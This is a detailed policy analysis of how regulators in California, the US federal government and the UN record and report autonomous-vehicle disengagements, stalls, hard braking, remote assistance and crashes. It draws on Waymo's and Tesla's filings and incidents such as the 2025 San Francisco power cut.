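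The report gives the time, the coordinates, the vehicle identification number and the speed limit. It also gives the number of minutes before someone drove the vehicle, what the company tried first, and how the vehicle left the lane. Other fields record whether the vehicle blocked an emergency vehicle or a fire or police station, interfered with an emergency scene, or stopped on rail tracks. The company must also say whether several of its vehicles were stuck at once within 50 metres of each other.

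This is the closest thing to a recovery log in California's rules, but it has no field for the cause. In 2023, activists in San Francisco disabled driverless cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. If a technician had to drive one of those cars away, the entry would look much the same as one for a car whose software had crashed.

On the form, a company can answer that the vehicle left the lane on a command from a remote assistant. That option doesn't fit the definition, because a vehicle that can drive itself away after receiving advice doesn't seem to need a human driver or a retrieval. Some companies may report these stops because the form lists the option, while others may follow the definition and leave them out.

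A smaller problem is that the time field measures the wait until a person drives the vehicle, so it is unclear what a company should enter if the vehicle is towed instead.

### Hard braking

Companies must report each time the automated system brakes at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and slows the vehicle by at least 3 metres per second (6.7 mph). This is about half the acceleration due to gravity, enough to throw a standing passenger forward.

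A car that brakes for the minimum half second has to brake at 6 metres per second squared to meet the threshold's 3 metres per second loss of speed, because braking at 5 removes only 2.5. Companies could also disagree about which speed loss to count. If a car brakes at 5.5 for half a second, losing 2.75 metres per second, and then eases off and loses another 2, the total is 4.75, but the hard braking alone falls short of 3. The more natural reading is that the hard braking itself must remove the 3 metres per second, and a company that uses the total will report more events.

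For each event, the company has to report what the system identified as the reason for braking: another vehicle, a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian, an object on the road, an object beside it, or no recognized object. A large share of "no recognized object" would suggest that the cars are braking for nothing. Other drivers don't expect this and may hit the car from behind. The California State Assembly paper cites an analysis in which 58% of the autonomous-vehicle crashes reported to DMV from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions. It also describes a federal investigation into hard braking by vehicles from Cruise, a former robotaxi company. The investigation ended in 2024 after a software recall.

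The definition of a braking event excludes roads with speed limits below 35 mph, which leaves out many of the streets where people walk and cycle. It also excludes any braking by a person. If a test driver brakes hard because the car hasn't reacted to a pedestrian, that doesn't count as a braking event, and it counts as a system failure only if the company decides that something malfunctioned.

### Why DMV dropped the old reports

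The DMV said it dropped disengagement reporting because it "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Disengagements, system failures and immobilizations can all mean that the automated system stopped driving, but companies also disengage their systems for voluntary or routine reasons. The DMV wanted data that reflect how the vehicles perform, rather than operational decisions or "conservative safety practices".

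This argument has some merit. A company that tells its drivers to take over early will have more takeovers than one that tells them to wait, even if both use identical cars, so a public ranking by disengagements penalizes the more careful company. But DMV cites no figures from the years of reports it had collected to show how many takeovers were precautionary or whether the rest were informative. And if the Assembly's wording is right, companies never had to report routine switch-offs. Some of the noise DMV complains about would then have come from over-reporting, which DMV could have reduced by clarifying the definition.

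The DMV had a better argument for the immobilization report, because it had been learning about stuck vehicles from social media and the news. In January 2023, San Francisco's county transportation authority described 911 calls about driverless cars blocking traffic, with stops lasting from minutes to hours. The authority thought the known incidents were probably a fraction of the total, since most happened late at night when few people were around to notice. Disengagement reports were a poor way to find these stops, particularly once the vehicles were in commercial service.

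### Three events under both sets of rules

The table applies the definitions to a precautionary takeover, a sensor fault and a driverless stall to show what the change adds and removes. All the vehicles in it have testing permits.

| Event | Annual disengagement report | 2026 monthly reports |
|---|---|---|
| A test driver takes over near a school as a precaution, and nothing has malfunctioned | Reportable if safety required it, or in every case on DMV's reading | Not reportable |
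| A laser sensor fails and the test driver takes over | Reportable | System failure |
| A laser sensor fails in a driverless car, which pulls into a parking bay and stops | Reportable if the autonomous mode was deactivated | Not reportable |
| A driverless car stalls in a travel lane and a technician drives it away | Reportable if safety required the deactivation | Immobilization |
| A driverless car stalls in a travel lane for 20 minutes and then drives on | Probably not reportable | Not reportable |

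DMV meant to exclude precautionary takeovers, but they can be hard to classify. Suppose a driver takes over because of a child on the pavement, and engineers replaying the recording the next day discover that the car had lost track of the child. The driver did not know about the tracking problem, so the company could argue that the takeover was not "in response to" a failure. A sensible reading would count it, since otherwise a failure would go unrecorded whenever the driver reacted before the car visibly went wrong.

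The sensor fault is straightforward to report under either set of rules if a test driver is on board, but if the car is driverless, the fault can be absent from the new reports. The system-failure report covers only takeovers and fallbacks by test drivers, and the immobilization report covers only active travel lanes. A driverless car that loses a sensor and parks outside those lanes has reached a minimal risk condition, as it should, but an engineer or regulator would still want to know how often it has to do this.

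A real crash shows the same gap. In October 2021 a test vehicle belonging to Pony.ai, a robotaxi company, hit a road divider and a traffic sign within 2.5 seconds of its automated driving system shutting down. According to the California State Assembly paper, federal investigators found that a diagnostic function could misread a harmless rounding discrepancy as an error in the vehicle's location. That is a malfunction, but the vehicle seems to have had no safety driver, since DMV required one when it later restored the company's permit. If so, the shutdown would not be a reportable system failure under the 2026 rules, because no test driver took over. DMV would learn of the shutdown from the crash report, but might not learn of it at all if the car had coasted to a stop at the roadside without hitting anything.

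The new rules work best for driverless stalls, because DMV will learn within weeks how long a stuck vehicle blocked a lane and who moved it. But they could leave out much of the largest recent example. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's vehicles stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get vehicles moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes. The Assembly paper presents the blackout as an example of immobilization, but it also says that the vehicles eventually completed their trips and returned to their depot. Under the rules, a vehicle that started moving again without a human driver or a retrieval was not immobilized. The 1,593 stops could therefore have produced hundreds of entries or very few, depending on how many needed someone to drive.

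### Was there a case for keeping them?

The Assembly paper records the end of disengagement reports without taking a position on it, but the definitions suggest a fairly good case for keeping the reports in some form.

Takeovers without a malfunction can be early evidence of a problem. The car that misjudged the left turn had no broken parts, but a regulator would want to know about the mistake before the company removes the driver. DMV uses these reports when deciding whether to allow testing without a driver. An application has to include the past year's system failures, with a full description of what contributed to each, but it no longer has to include other takeovers.

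The annual reports already included a reason for each disengagement, so the DMV could also have added one column that classified those reasons using a standard list. Readers who considered precautionary takeovers meaningless could then have filtered them out, but they can't add events that companies never reported.

Companies still have discretion after the change. A company used to decide whether safety had required a takeover, and now it decides whether the takeover was a response to a malfunction. The new judgment may be easier to check, because a malfunction often leaves traces in the vehicle's log, but California DMV sees the log only if it asks. Companies do have a reason to be careful, because the adopted deployment rules let DMV suspend or revoke a permit over incorrect or misleading information in a company's data reports.

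This case is weaker because the companies would have supplied the reasons too. A column in which 90% of takeovers are "precautionary" would be hard to interpret, and an unscrupulous company could put awkward events there. The column would still have given DMV a list of events to ask about. On balance, adding the immobilization report was a clear improvement, but DMV could have kept the record of takeovers as well, with more paperwork for the companies.

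### When the first data are due

Companies must start filing the new reports 120 days after the rules took effect. If the rules took effect on 28 April 2026, the day the DMV announced them, the 120 days ended on 26 August. The reports on system failures, immobilizations and miles for September, the first full month, would then be due on 15 October, so none covering a full month has come due as of 7 October 2026.

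The reporting sections require companies to submit their files to the DMV, but they don't require the DMV to publish them. Companies must also submit a version with confidential business information redacted and justify each redaction. The public may be able to obtain that version under the state's public records law.

The last annual report ends on 30 November 2025 and the monthly reports begin in late August 2026, so almost nine months of testing may also be missing from both series. Some of it will appear in permit applications, which have to cover the previous year's system failures, but only for companies that apply.

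When the new figures arrive, they will probably look much better than the old ones. In the invented example of 100,000 test miles and 40 takeovers, the company would now have to report only the five takeovers caused by failures. Its reported figure would change from one disengagement per 2,500 miles to one system failure per 20,000 miles, even though its cars and drivers had not changed.

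## Does help from a remote operator count as a takeover?

Advice from a remote assistant is an intervention but, unlike remote driving, not a takeover, and California's reports mostly leave it out. But some vehicles don't move until a person answers them, so they depend on that help even though they formally keep control.

Much of the public information about remote help comes from answers to questions that US Senator Edward Markey sent to seven companies on 3 February 2026. Most of the companies described their remote staff as advisers. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, compared them to the dispatchers who help human truck drivers. Only Tesla reported that its remote staff sometimes drive the vehicles.

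### How a session runs

In a typical advice session described in Motional's letter, a robotaxi meets unusual traffic controls at a pick-up area, stops, and sends a remote agent a request that describes the situation and proposes a plan. The agent approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes to get round a blockage. The automated system checks its surroundings again and carries out the manoeuvre only if the way is clear. If advice doesn't solve the problem, the car stays stopped and Motional may send someone to it.

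At Waymo, software matches each request from a car with an available agent who has the right certification. Tasks range from checking whether a cabin is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. The agent answers, usually within seconds, then stops following the car and returns to the pool. The car can reject the answer or delay acting on it. In one example that Waymo gave the senator, a car held back from a suggested route because a cyclist was about to cross it. Waymo also wrote that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an agent answers.

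A Tesla session can begin the same way, with a request from the car or a rider. Tesla's operators can give advice, change the car's path, set a new waypoint or reboot a system. If none of that works, they can ask for direct control. They get it only if the automated system grants it, after checks on the connection and the car's health, and can then drive at no more than 10 mph. Tesla's letter is inconsistent about how fast the car can be moving when an operator takes control. The limit is 2 mph in one answer, but the car must be stationary in another.

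Some commands fall between advice and driving. Tesla's operators can "nudge" a car a short distance forwards or backwards, and Tesla lists this separately from direct control. Waymo has a tool that lets a specially trained agent prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 mph, at a fixed steering angle. Waymo doesn't regard this as remote driving, and told the senator that nobody had used the tool outside training.

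One way to classify a nudge is by who chooses the steering and whether the automated system can still refuse. If a person sets the steering angle and the car just follows it, that person has taken control, even if only for a few metres. The nudge is closer to advice if the system plans the movement and can stop for a pedestrian. Neither letter gives enough detail to determine which case applies.

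### What to log at each step

The table gives two versions of an invented case in which a robotaxi stops behind a delivery van. An operator advises the robotaxi in one version and drives it in the other.

| Step | What to log | Advice | Remote driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Time, sender, question, and whether the car can go on without an answer | 18:00:00, from the car: "Pass on the left?" Cannot go on | 18:00:00, from a safety monitor: "Car won't move." Cannot go on |
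| Wait | When an operator opened the session | 18:00:45 | 18:00:45 |
| Answer | Operator, view on the screen, reply or commands | "Yes", 18:00:52 | Took control 18:01:30; steering and speed commands |
| Car's response | Followed, changed, delayed or rejected | Delayed 6 seconds for a cyclist, then followed | Granted control, capped speed at 10 mph |
| Result | What happened next, and when | Passed the van at 18:01:10 | Passed the van; system driving again at 18:02:15 |

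All seven companies told the senator that they log or record remote sessions, but their descriptions suggest that some information could be lost. Aurora starts recording when the specialist opens the remote-assistance software, so the length of any earlier wait has to come from the truck's own log. After a session ends, May Mobility, which runs driverless vehicles in several US cities, doesn't keep the raw data it streamed to its agent. It does record the agent's screen, so an investigator could probably still see what the agent saw.

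The sender field needs more options than "car" and "rider". Tesla wrote in its letter that it uses remote assistance only when the car or a rider asks for help, but in both of its known Austin crashes under remote control, the safety monitor had asked.

The wait for an operator is different from latency, the time a signal takes to travel. Waymo gave median one-way latencies of about 150 milliseconds for agents in the United States and 250 for those in the Philippines. For a car waiting at a junction, these delays are trivial beside a wait of even half a minute, but they matter much more when someone is driving remotely. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office based on the companies' answers, cites research suggesting that a latency of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Tesla gave the senator no latency figures.

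The car's response should have its own field because a car can stay in control and still do the wrong thing on a person's advice. According to the senator's report, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote operator. A log of who had control would show the automated system driving throughout. To show the operator's part in the mistake, the log would also need the car's question, the operator's answer and a response field marked "followed".

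### The barricade crash

In January 2026, a Tesla operator took control of a robotaxi in Austin and drove it into a temporary barricade at a construction site, which counts as a takeover by any reasonable definition. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that the car was traveling at about 9 mph with a safety monitor and no passengers aboard.

The speed was within the 10 mph limit that Tesla described two months later, as was the 8 mph speed in the July 2025 fence crash. A low limit makes such crashes milder, but the operator still has to see the obstacle in time. At 9 mph, a car travels about 1.2 metres during a 300-millisecond delay, and further while the operator reacts. Without data on the session's delay and the operator's camera view, nobody outside Tesla can tell whether the operator saw the barricade late, misjudged the gap or steered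 badly.

Markey asked each company to describe every recorded crash, disengagement or near-miss that involved remote assistance. Tesla did not answer that question, or those about how often operators help, how long the connection takes and what internal policies operators follow, citing trade secrets. The public knows about the barricade crash only because federal rules required a crash report.

### No company publishes its request rate

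All seven companies refused to tell the senator how often their remote staff help. Waymo keeps detailed figures but called them trade secrets. It also said that requests for help per mile have fallen, and that the raw number is "not material" to understanding how well its system performs. May Mobility argued that companies don't measure remote help in a standard way, so comparisons could mislead.

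Motional came closest to an answer. In 2022, about 90% of its remote interactions involved unusual stationary obstacles, and now about 6% do. The company credits better lane changes and obstacle avoidance, which is plausible. But these percentages don't show how often the cars need help. For example, 90 requests about obstacles would be 90% of 100 requests but only 6% of 1,500. Motional's cars could now need less help with obstacles and more help overall.

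Waymo's staffing figures give a rough upper limit on how much remote help its vehicles receive. About 70 agents are on duty at any time for a fleet of more than 3,000 vehicles, which drive over 4 million miles and complete over 400,000 paid trips a week. Staffing at that level around the clock provides 11,760 agent hours a week, or less than 11 seconds per mile and less than two minutes per trip. Those hours include idle time and jobs such as checking for litter.

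These figures show that there are too few staff for a person to watch each car, but enough to give frequent help. If each answer took ten seconds, they could give about one per mile. The real rate is presumably much lower, since a company needs spare capacity for busy periods, but how much lower can't be calculated from the staffing figures.

### When the requests themselves stopped the cars

On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. They also sent a burst of confirmation requests, and the resulting backlog left some cars waiting and added to the congestion.

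Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates the state's robotaxi passenger services. Some traffic lights were out by noon, and for the first few hours the cars had no notable trouble with them. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose well above normal and answers slowed. Cars waiting for confirmation stayed at the junctions. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m.

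Even a modest excess of requests can quickly cause delays if it lasts. If agents can answer 100 requests a minute and the cars send 90, every car gets an answer promptly. If the cars start sending 120, the backlog grows by 20 a minute and reaches 200 requests after ten minutes. A car that asks then waits two minutes, and one that asks ten minutes later waits four, even though no car has broken down and the agents are working as fast as before.

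A car waiting at a junction may also lengthen the queue by blocking others. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre at Stanford University, pointed to pictures of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Clearing them may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote staff treat each car as a separate case.

San Francisco's emergency dispatchers can also ask Waymo to move a car by calling a hotline, and Waymo acknowledged that the surge had delayed answers there too, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that the dispatchers' 31 calls took two hours and 36 minutes in all, most of it on hold. It also describes an ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late because a disabled Waymo was in the way, but it doesn't explain why the car had stopped.

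Philip Koopman, an autonomous vehicle safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure. That seems mostly right, since Waymo could have added staff or pulled the cars off the road earlier. But the cars' design contributed, because they sent the requests and waited for answers. To address both, Waymo now has an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals and can mark an area as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests.

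ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) reports that a Waymo director said at a March 2026 hearing that cars with this information "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark lights. This should prevent a repeat of the same queue. Because someone at Waymo supplies the missing information once for the whole area, the request rate will also fall, even if the cars are no better at reading a junction. A good log would record that message as an intervention affecting every car that received it.

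### Would California hear about a stall that advice cleared?

Suppose a driverless car stops in a traffic lane for five minutes, a remote assistant tells it to go around an obstacle, and it drives away by itself. Under California's 2026 rules, this is not an immobilization, because nobody intervened manually. In its reasons for the rule, California DMV gives two examples of manual intervention: a human driving a car that has manual controls, and a remote driver supporting a car that has none. A remote assistant does neither, so the company would have nothing to report, even though the form has an option for a remote assistant's command.

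CPUC (2024) instead required companies to report "stoppage events", in which a vehicle gets stuck. According to Waymo's filing, the stop must last at least 120 seconds and the vehicle must be unable to proceed without outside help, which includes advice. The table applies both definitions to a driverless car in an active traffic lane.

| Length of stop | How it ends | DMV immobilization? | CPUC stoppage event? |
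|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | The car drives on after advice | No | No |
| 5 minutes | The car drives on after advice | No | Yes |
| 1 minute | A remote driver moves the car | Yes | No |
| 30 minutes | A technician drives the car away | Yes | Yes |

The power cut shows how much the two counts can differ. Waymo had 829 vehicles in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m., and it logged 1,593 stoppage events there. In more than 96% of them, the car then drove on by itself. People retrieved the car in the rest, at most about 64, and some of those cars were already parked out of the way. If the DMV's new rules had been in force, at most a few dozen of the stops would therefore have counted as immobilizations.

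Both numbers are imperfect measures of how often the cars had trouble. The 1,593 includes some ordinary traffic delays, and Waymo points out that nobody can be certain a car needed the advice it received unless an expert reviews each stop. The DMV's count would leave out every car that blocked a junction until an agent answered.

At a CPUC conference on 9 January 2026, Waymo declined to say how many vehicles had stalled, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). It disclosed the figure three weeks later but maintained that stoppage data in its quarterly reports should stay confidential. The city still has no access to data on where each car stopped or for how long.

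### Normal operation or hidden dependence?

The companies say that advice is an ordinary part of running a fleet. A car may request context even when it could confidently proceed, so a request doesn't prove that it was stuck. Publishing the number of requests could also penalize a cautious company, much as disengagement counts did. Some outsiders also see little to be shocked by. Changing Lanes, a transport newsletter, argues that remote assistance is neither new nor particularly interesting to anyone who has been paying attention.

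Markey's office takes the opposite view, arguing that the cars still rely heavily on human intervention if people frequently help them, even when nobody is steering them remotely, and that withholding the rate of help hides how autonomous the cars are. SFMTA argues more narrowly that the number, duration and location of stoppages on public roads should be public so that cities can plan for emergencies.

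Part of the disagreement is about what to count. Suppose a fleet drives 100,000 miles and sends 1,000 requests for help. The cars resolve 800 themselves before anyone answers. A remote agent approves the car's plan in 150 and changes it in the other 50.

| What counts as help | Events | Miles per event |
|---|---|---|
| Every request | 1,000 | 100 |
| Every answered request | 200 | 500 |
| Every answer that changed the plan | 50 | 2,000 |

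The companies are right that the first row is a poor measure of dependence. The last row can also be misleading, because it leaves out approvals. In San Francisco, cars blocked junctions while waiting for someone to confirm a plan they already had. The most informative figures would be how often a car could not continue until someone answered, and how long it waited. Requests sent while the car keeps driving would not count, which addresses the companies' main objection.

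On balance, the case for publishing is stronger. Advice shouldn't count as a takeover, since that would blur the difference between a car that received a "yes" and one that a person drove into a barricade. But the power cut showed that a fleet can depend on advice to keep moving, and that outsiders may not notice until the answers slow down. Markey also anticipated the complaint about raw counts by asking for the proportion of sessions in which human input changed the car's driving plan. Waymo could give a fuller answer with data it already collects, since it tracks requests by city and time of day to schedule enough agents.

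## What do other rules require to be recorded or reported?

California requires companies to report failures and stalls to its regulators. Other rules instead require the vehicle to have a recorder that stores certain events, whether or not anyone asks to see them.

If a car on a motorway prompts its driver to take over and the driver does so without trouble, a recorder can store when control passed, but nobody outside the car will know unless someone reads the memory. A report reaches the authority without anyone having to look for it, but only if companies must report safe takeovers. The US federal order requires only reports, and it covers only crashes. The United Nations (UN) began by requiring a recorder in cars that keep their lane by themselves, and its newest rules require both a recorder and reports.

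### Which crashes US companies have to report

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) is the current version of the federal crash-reporting order. It took effect on 16 June 2025 and runs until April 2028. It covers automated driving systems (Levels 3 to 5) and Level 2 driver assistance, in which the car can steer and control its speed but the driver must stay fully engaged. The order applies only to vehicles made primarily for public roads, so it would not require anyone to report a fall by one of the forest robots, and it probably doesn't cover pavement delivery robots either.

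The order defines a crash as a physical impact between a vehicle and another road user or property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. The automated vehicle doesn't have to touch anything. If a robotaxi brakes sharply for no reason and the car behind swerves into a parked van, the robotaxi company may have to report the crash, because its vehicle may have contributed to the impact. If the car behind stops without hitting anything, the company doesn't have to report the incident.

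The deadline depends on how serious the crash was:

| Deadline | Systems covered | What the crash involved |
|---|---|---|
| Five calendar days after the company learns of it | Automated driving and Level 2 | A death, a trip to hospital for treatment, an airbag deployment, or a collision with a vulnerable road user |
| Five calendar days after the company learns of it | Automated driving only | A vehicle towed away |
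| The 15th of the following month | Automated driving only | Other crashes with property damage expected to exceed $1,000 |
| The 15th of the following month | Automated driving only | Less damage, if the automated vehicle was the only vehicle involved or struck another vehicle or object |

The first two rows apply to everyone in the crash, so a crash counts even if only the other car is towed. A vulnerable road user is anyone who isn't inside a motor vehicle with more than three wheels, so the term includes motorcyclists and people in wheelchairs.

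Tesla's fence crash in Austin belongs in the monthly group because it met none of the five-day criteria. The car that backed into a pole also belongs there, even if the damage came to only $50, because it hit an object and no other vehicle was involved. If another driver had tapped the same car while it was standing still and done $50 of damage, Tesla would not have had to file a report.

That last exclusion was new in 2025. The previous version of the order required companies to report every crash involving an automated driving system. Excluding minor bumps caused by other drivers is sensible if the purpose is to find defects, but it means a company's crash total could have fallen after June 2025 without any change in its vehicles. A fair comparison of the two periods requires removing from the earlier total the crashes that the new version no longer covers.

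The deadlines run from the day the company receives notice of the crash, and a news story or a lawsuit counts as notice. A monthly report can arrive about 15 to 45 days after the company learns of the crash. For the more serious crashes, the company must file an update if it receives materially new information about any of nine fields, including the vehicle's identity, whether the system was engaged and the written account of what happened. The order doesn't require updates to the monthly reports, although it directs companies to contact NHTSA about errors.

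### Crashes after a takeover

Because the order covers crashes within 30 seconds of automated driving, a company can't avoid it by having its system hand over control just before an impact. The order also covers crashes within 30 seconds of an attempt to switch the system on, even if the system doesn't turn on.

| Event in a test vehicle | Federal report? |
|---|---|
| The driver takes over and knocks down a road sign 10 seconds later | Yes |
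| The driver takes over and knocks down a road sign 40 seconds later | No |
| The driver tries to switch the system on, it refuses, and the car hits a sign 20 seconds later | Yes |
| The driver takes over and steers past the sign | No |

Thirty seconds is generous for a driver in the car, who will usually have avoided the danger or hit something by then, but a remote driver can easily need longer to steer carefully around an obstacle. In the invented example of a robotaxi stuck behind a delivery van, the remote driver had control for 45 seconds. If the robotaxi had hit the van 40 seconds into that manoeuvre, the automated system would have stopped driving more than 30 seconds before the impact, and on a literal reading the company would not have to report the crash. A company might still consider the system engaged if it was limiting the car's speed at the time, as Tesla's does, but the order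 doesn't specify this.

### Why safe takeovers are missing from the federal data

A takeover that prevents a crash leaves no impact to report. The order says NHTSA will consider information about other incidents and may open a defect investigation because of it, but that information has to come from another source, such as a complaint or a news report.

NHTSA's older early-warning rules provide little information about crashes involving automated systems. According to *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, the agency's 2026 justification for continuing to collect the crash reports, the older rules require reports only every three months, and only for a limited set of deaths and injuries where someone has alleged a defect. Those reports also don't identify which vehicles have automated systems.

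Even when a takeover ends in a crash, the public may not learn much about it. Companies can ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential: the version of the automated system, whether the vehicle was inside its operational design domain, and the written account. These are among the most useful facts about a failed recovery. NHTSA doesn't treat the other fields as confidential. The company has to justify each request and NHTSA can refuse it, but the public file may still show little more than the time, place and damage.

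The 2025 changes also shrank the collection of crash reports. Companies used to have one day to report the most serious crashes, which meant keeping staff available at weekends. They now have five days. The longer deadline probably does little harm, because NHTSA found that it often didn't follow up for several days and that most companies contacted it directly after particularly noteworthy crashes.

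A less obvious loss is that companies no longer have to file a monthly report confirming that they had nothing to report. California still requires this confirmation in its own monthly reports.

NHTSA also stopped requiring several companies to report the same crash. If the developer of a driving system and the operator of the fleet both know about a crash, one report is enough unless the other company has materially different information. The agency says that duplicates added little and sometimes caused confusion. That is plausible for a simple collision, but a crash during a remote rescue could involve one company's operator and another company's software. NHTSA may get only one account of such a crash if the companies don't consider their information materially different.

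NHTSA estimates that companies now spend a total of 19,208 hours a year on the reports, down 39% from 31,319. The agency needs approval from the White House budget office to continue collecting them. According to a U.S. Department of Transportation notice, it has requested another three years, after a round of public comment that drew 14 responses. The law firm Sidley noted that the department's spring 2025 agenda still included a proposal to turn most of the order into a regulation. A regulation would be more durable than the order, which has an end date, but it would not cover safe takeovers if it only repeated the order's triggers.

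### The recorder in UN Regulation 157

The UN's vehicle rules, negotiated at its commission UNECE, set conditions that a type of vehicle has to meet for approval, and countries that apply a regulation recognise one another's approvals. *UN Regulation No 157* (UNECE, 2021) covers automated lane-keeping systems, which it describes as controlling the vehicle's steering and speed for extended periods without further commands from the driver. The system has primary control while it is active. The regulation has been in force since 22 January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations treaty record. The European Union planned to make it compulsory for automated vehicles, while approving fully automated vehicles under its own rules.

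The regulation's recorder is called a data storage system for automated driving. According to minutes collected by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, its main purposes are to monitor the overall safety of automated driving systems and to identify when the system was in control. Lawyers may also use the data to decide who was liable for a crash, but the negotiators agreed that this was not the main aim.

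The recorder has to register each switch between the driver and the system, whether or not the car hits anything, to show who was in control at a given moment. It should therefore record safe takeovers too, which is the main advantage of this design over the US order. An investigator with a complete list of switches could also add up the hours of automated driving, which are needed to calculate a takeover rate.

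An engineer could use a list of switches to determine whether the driver or the system was steering when a car drifted onto the hard shoulder, but not what the system had detected beforehand or what it would have done if the driver had waited another second.

The recorder also logs some events in which control never passes between the system and the driver. When negotiators extended the regulation to lane changes in 2022, they added more events to the record, including lane changes that the system starts and then abandons. Records of abandoned lane changes are useful because they show the system recovering from a problem on its own, which crash reports and takeover counts would miss.

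A draft referred to an aborted lane change "procedure", and the negotiators considered changing this to "manoeuvre". The choice affects what the recorder stores if the procedure includes signalling and the manoeuvre begins only when the car moves sideways. In that case, if a car signals, detects a motorcycle and cancels before moving sideways, the event would be recorded only under the "procedure" wording. Two manufacturers that read the terms differently could record different numbers of aborted lane changes on the same road.

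### The newer UN rules

In June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum adopted what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. The regulations require continuous monitoring and reporting, as well as an on-board recorder.

The UN has two texts because it has two separate agreements on vehicle rules. Regulation 185 covers the approval of vehicles with automated driving systems, and Global Technical Regulation 26 sets out similar requirements under the other agreement. Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified countries of the draft on 30 July 2026. Unless more than a fifth of the parties object, it will count as adopted after six months, so no earlier than the end of January 2027.

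The new recorder will probably store more than changes of control. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes a correction, proposed in April 2026, that would require recording images from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after it. The images would show an investigator what was in front of the car, which a list of control changes can't do.

Fourteen seconds of images can miss the cause of a problem, as can the delivery robot's short rolling buffer. If a remote driver takes control of a stopped car and hits a fence 15 seconds later, the images won't show why the car stopped unless the stop, as well as the collision, triggers the recorder.

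Manufacturers' reports could fill some of these gaps. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the global regulation sets up a framework for monitoring and reporting after vehicles go on sale, to maintain safety over their lifetime. This is broader than the US order, which concerns individual crashes, but how useful it is for studying takeovers will depend on what manufacturers have to count.

The European Commission has suggested measures that could identify near misses without anyone having to decide whether a takeover was necessary. In a paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, it tested several of them on a driving dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Using the distance to the vehicle ahead, a randomly chosen crash would be rated riskier than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time (a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is no better than guessing). Time to collision, roughly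 how long two vehicles have before they hit each other at their current speeds, scored 0.832.

These results are decent, but telling crashes apart from normal driving is easier than predicting which takeovers prevented a crash. The measures also don't detect stalls. If a robotaxi waits for an hour at an empty junction, its following distance won't show a problem because there is no vehicle ahead.

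### What the new rules leave open

Papers for a UN working group's meeting in Sydney on 6–9 October 2026 show that governments are still discussing when a takeover begins, what to record after a safe stop, and how to define remote help.

A takeover may happen over a period of time. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council want the system to release control gradually as the driver takes over, and to be able to increase its control again if the vehicle responds unsafely. If the driver isn't suitably engaged by the end of the time allowed, the system would end the handover and bring the vehicle to a safe stop. They also propose that an early warning to get ready should not count as the start of the handover.

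Their proposals would affect even a measure as simple as how long a takeover takes. Suppose the car warns the driver at 0 seconds and starts the handover at 20. The driver takes the wheel at 24, and the system gives up control fully at 27. The takeover took 27 seconds from the warning, 7 from the start of the handover, or 3 from the driver's first action. If a recorder stores only the switch at 27 seconds, its data can't show whether the handover was calm or late and rushed. It would also miss a failed attempt, in which the driver took the wheel so badly that the system took control back, because that takeover was never completed. The log needs the start and end of every handover, including those that fail.

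The UK has raised questions about what happens after a car has stopped safely, which the new rules call a mitigated risk condition. A car may stop this way because of a fault, a collision, a remote command, leaving its operational design domain, or a driver who didn't take over. The UK's paper covers whether the automated feature should then switch off, and what companies should record and report afterwards. For recovery, this is the most important gap in the new rules. If the recorder stops when the feature switches off, the log will end just as the recovery begins. An investigator could find out why a car stopped in a tunnel but not how long it stayed there.

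Another British paper sorts remote help into four categories. Two of them, remote assistance and remote driving, match the distinction in California's rules. The other two are remote termination, which disables automated features until someone lifts the restriction, and remote fleet management, which means observing vehicles without driving them. The UK suggests agreeing on definitions first, without new requirements, and then possibly regulating what a vehicle does when expected remote support doesn't arrive. This happened to Waymo's cars during the San Francisco power cut. Such a rule would be more useful with a record of how long each car waited, which a definition of remote assistance doesn't provide by itself.

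The US may eventually address the same gap through voluntary guidance. NHTSA opened a consultation on 31 July 2026, and its possible topics include remote assistance and data reporting. Comments are due by 31 July 2027, so final guidance is unlikely before then.

### Which rules would capture a safe takeover?

The table compares the federal and UN rules with California's monthly reports. Inside Global Tech points out that companies in California have to comply with both the state and federal rules, which overlap.

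| Rule | Trigger | Main fields | Who receives the data | Exposure | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal order | A crash within 30 seconds of automated driving | Vehicle, system engagement, severity, damage, written account | NHTSA, which publishes most fields | Not required | Mostly left to the written account |
| UN Regulation 157 recorder | Changes of control; aborted lane changes | When the system was in control | Whoever reads the recorder | Hours of automated driving, if the list of switches is complete | When the system started driving again |
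| UN Regulation 185, not yet in force | Recorder events and in-service monitoring | Images around a triggering event, as proposed in April 2026 | Whoever reads the recorder; authorities, for the manufacturer's reports | Depends on what manufacturers have to count | Recording after a safe stop still under discussion |
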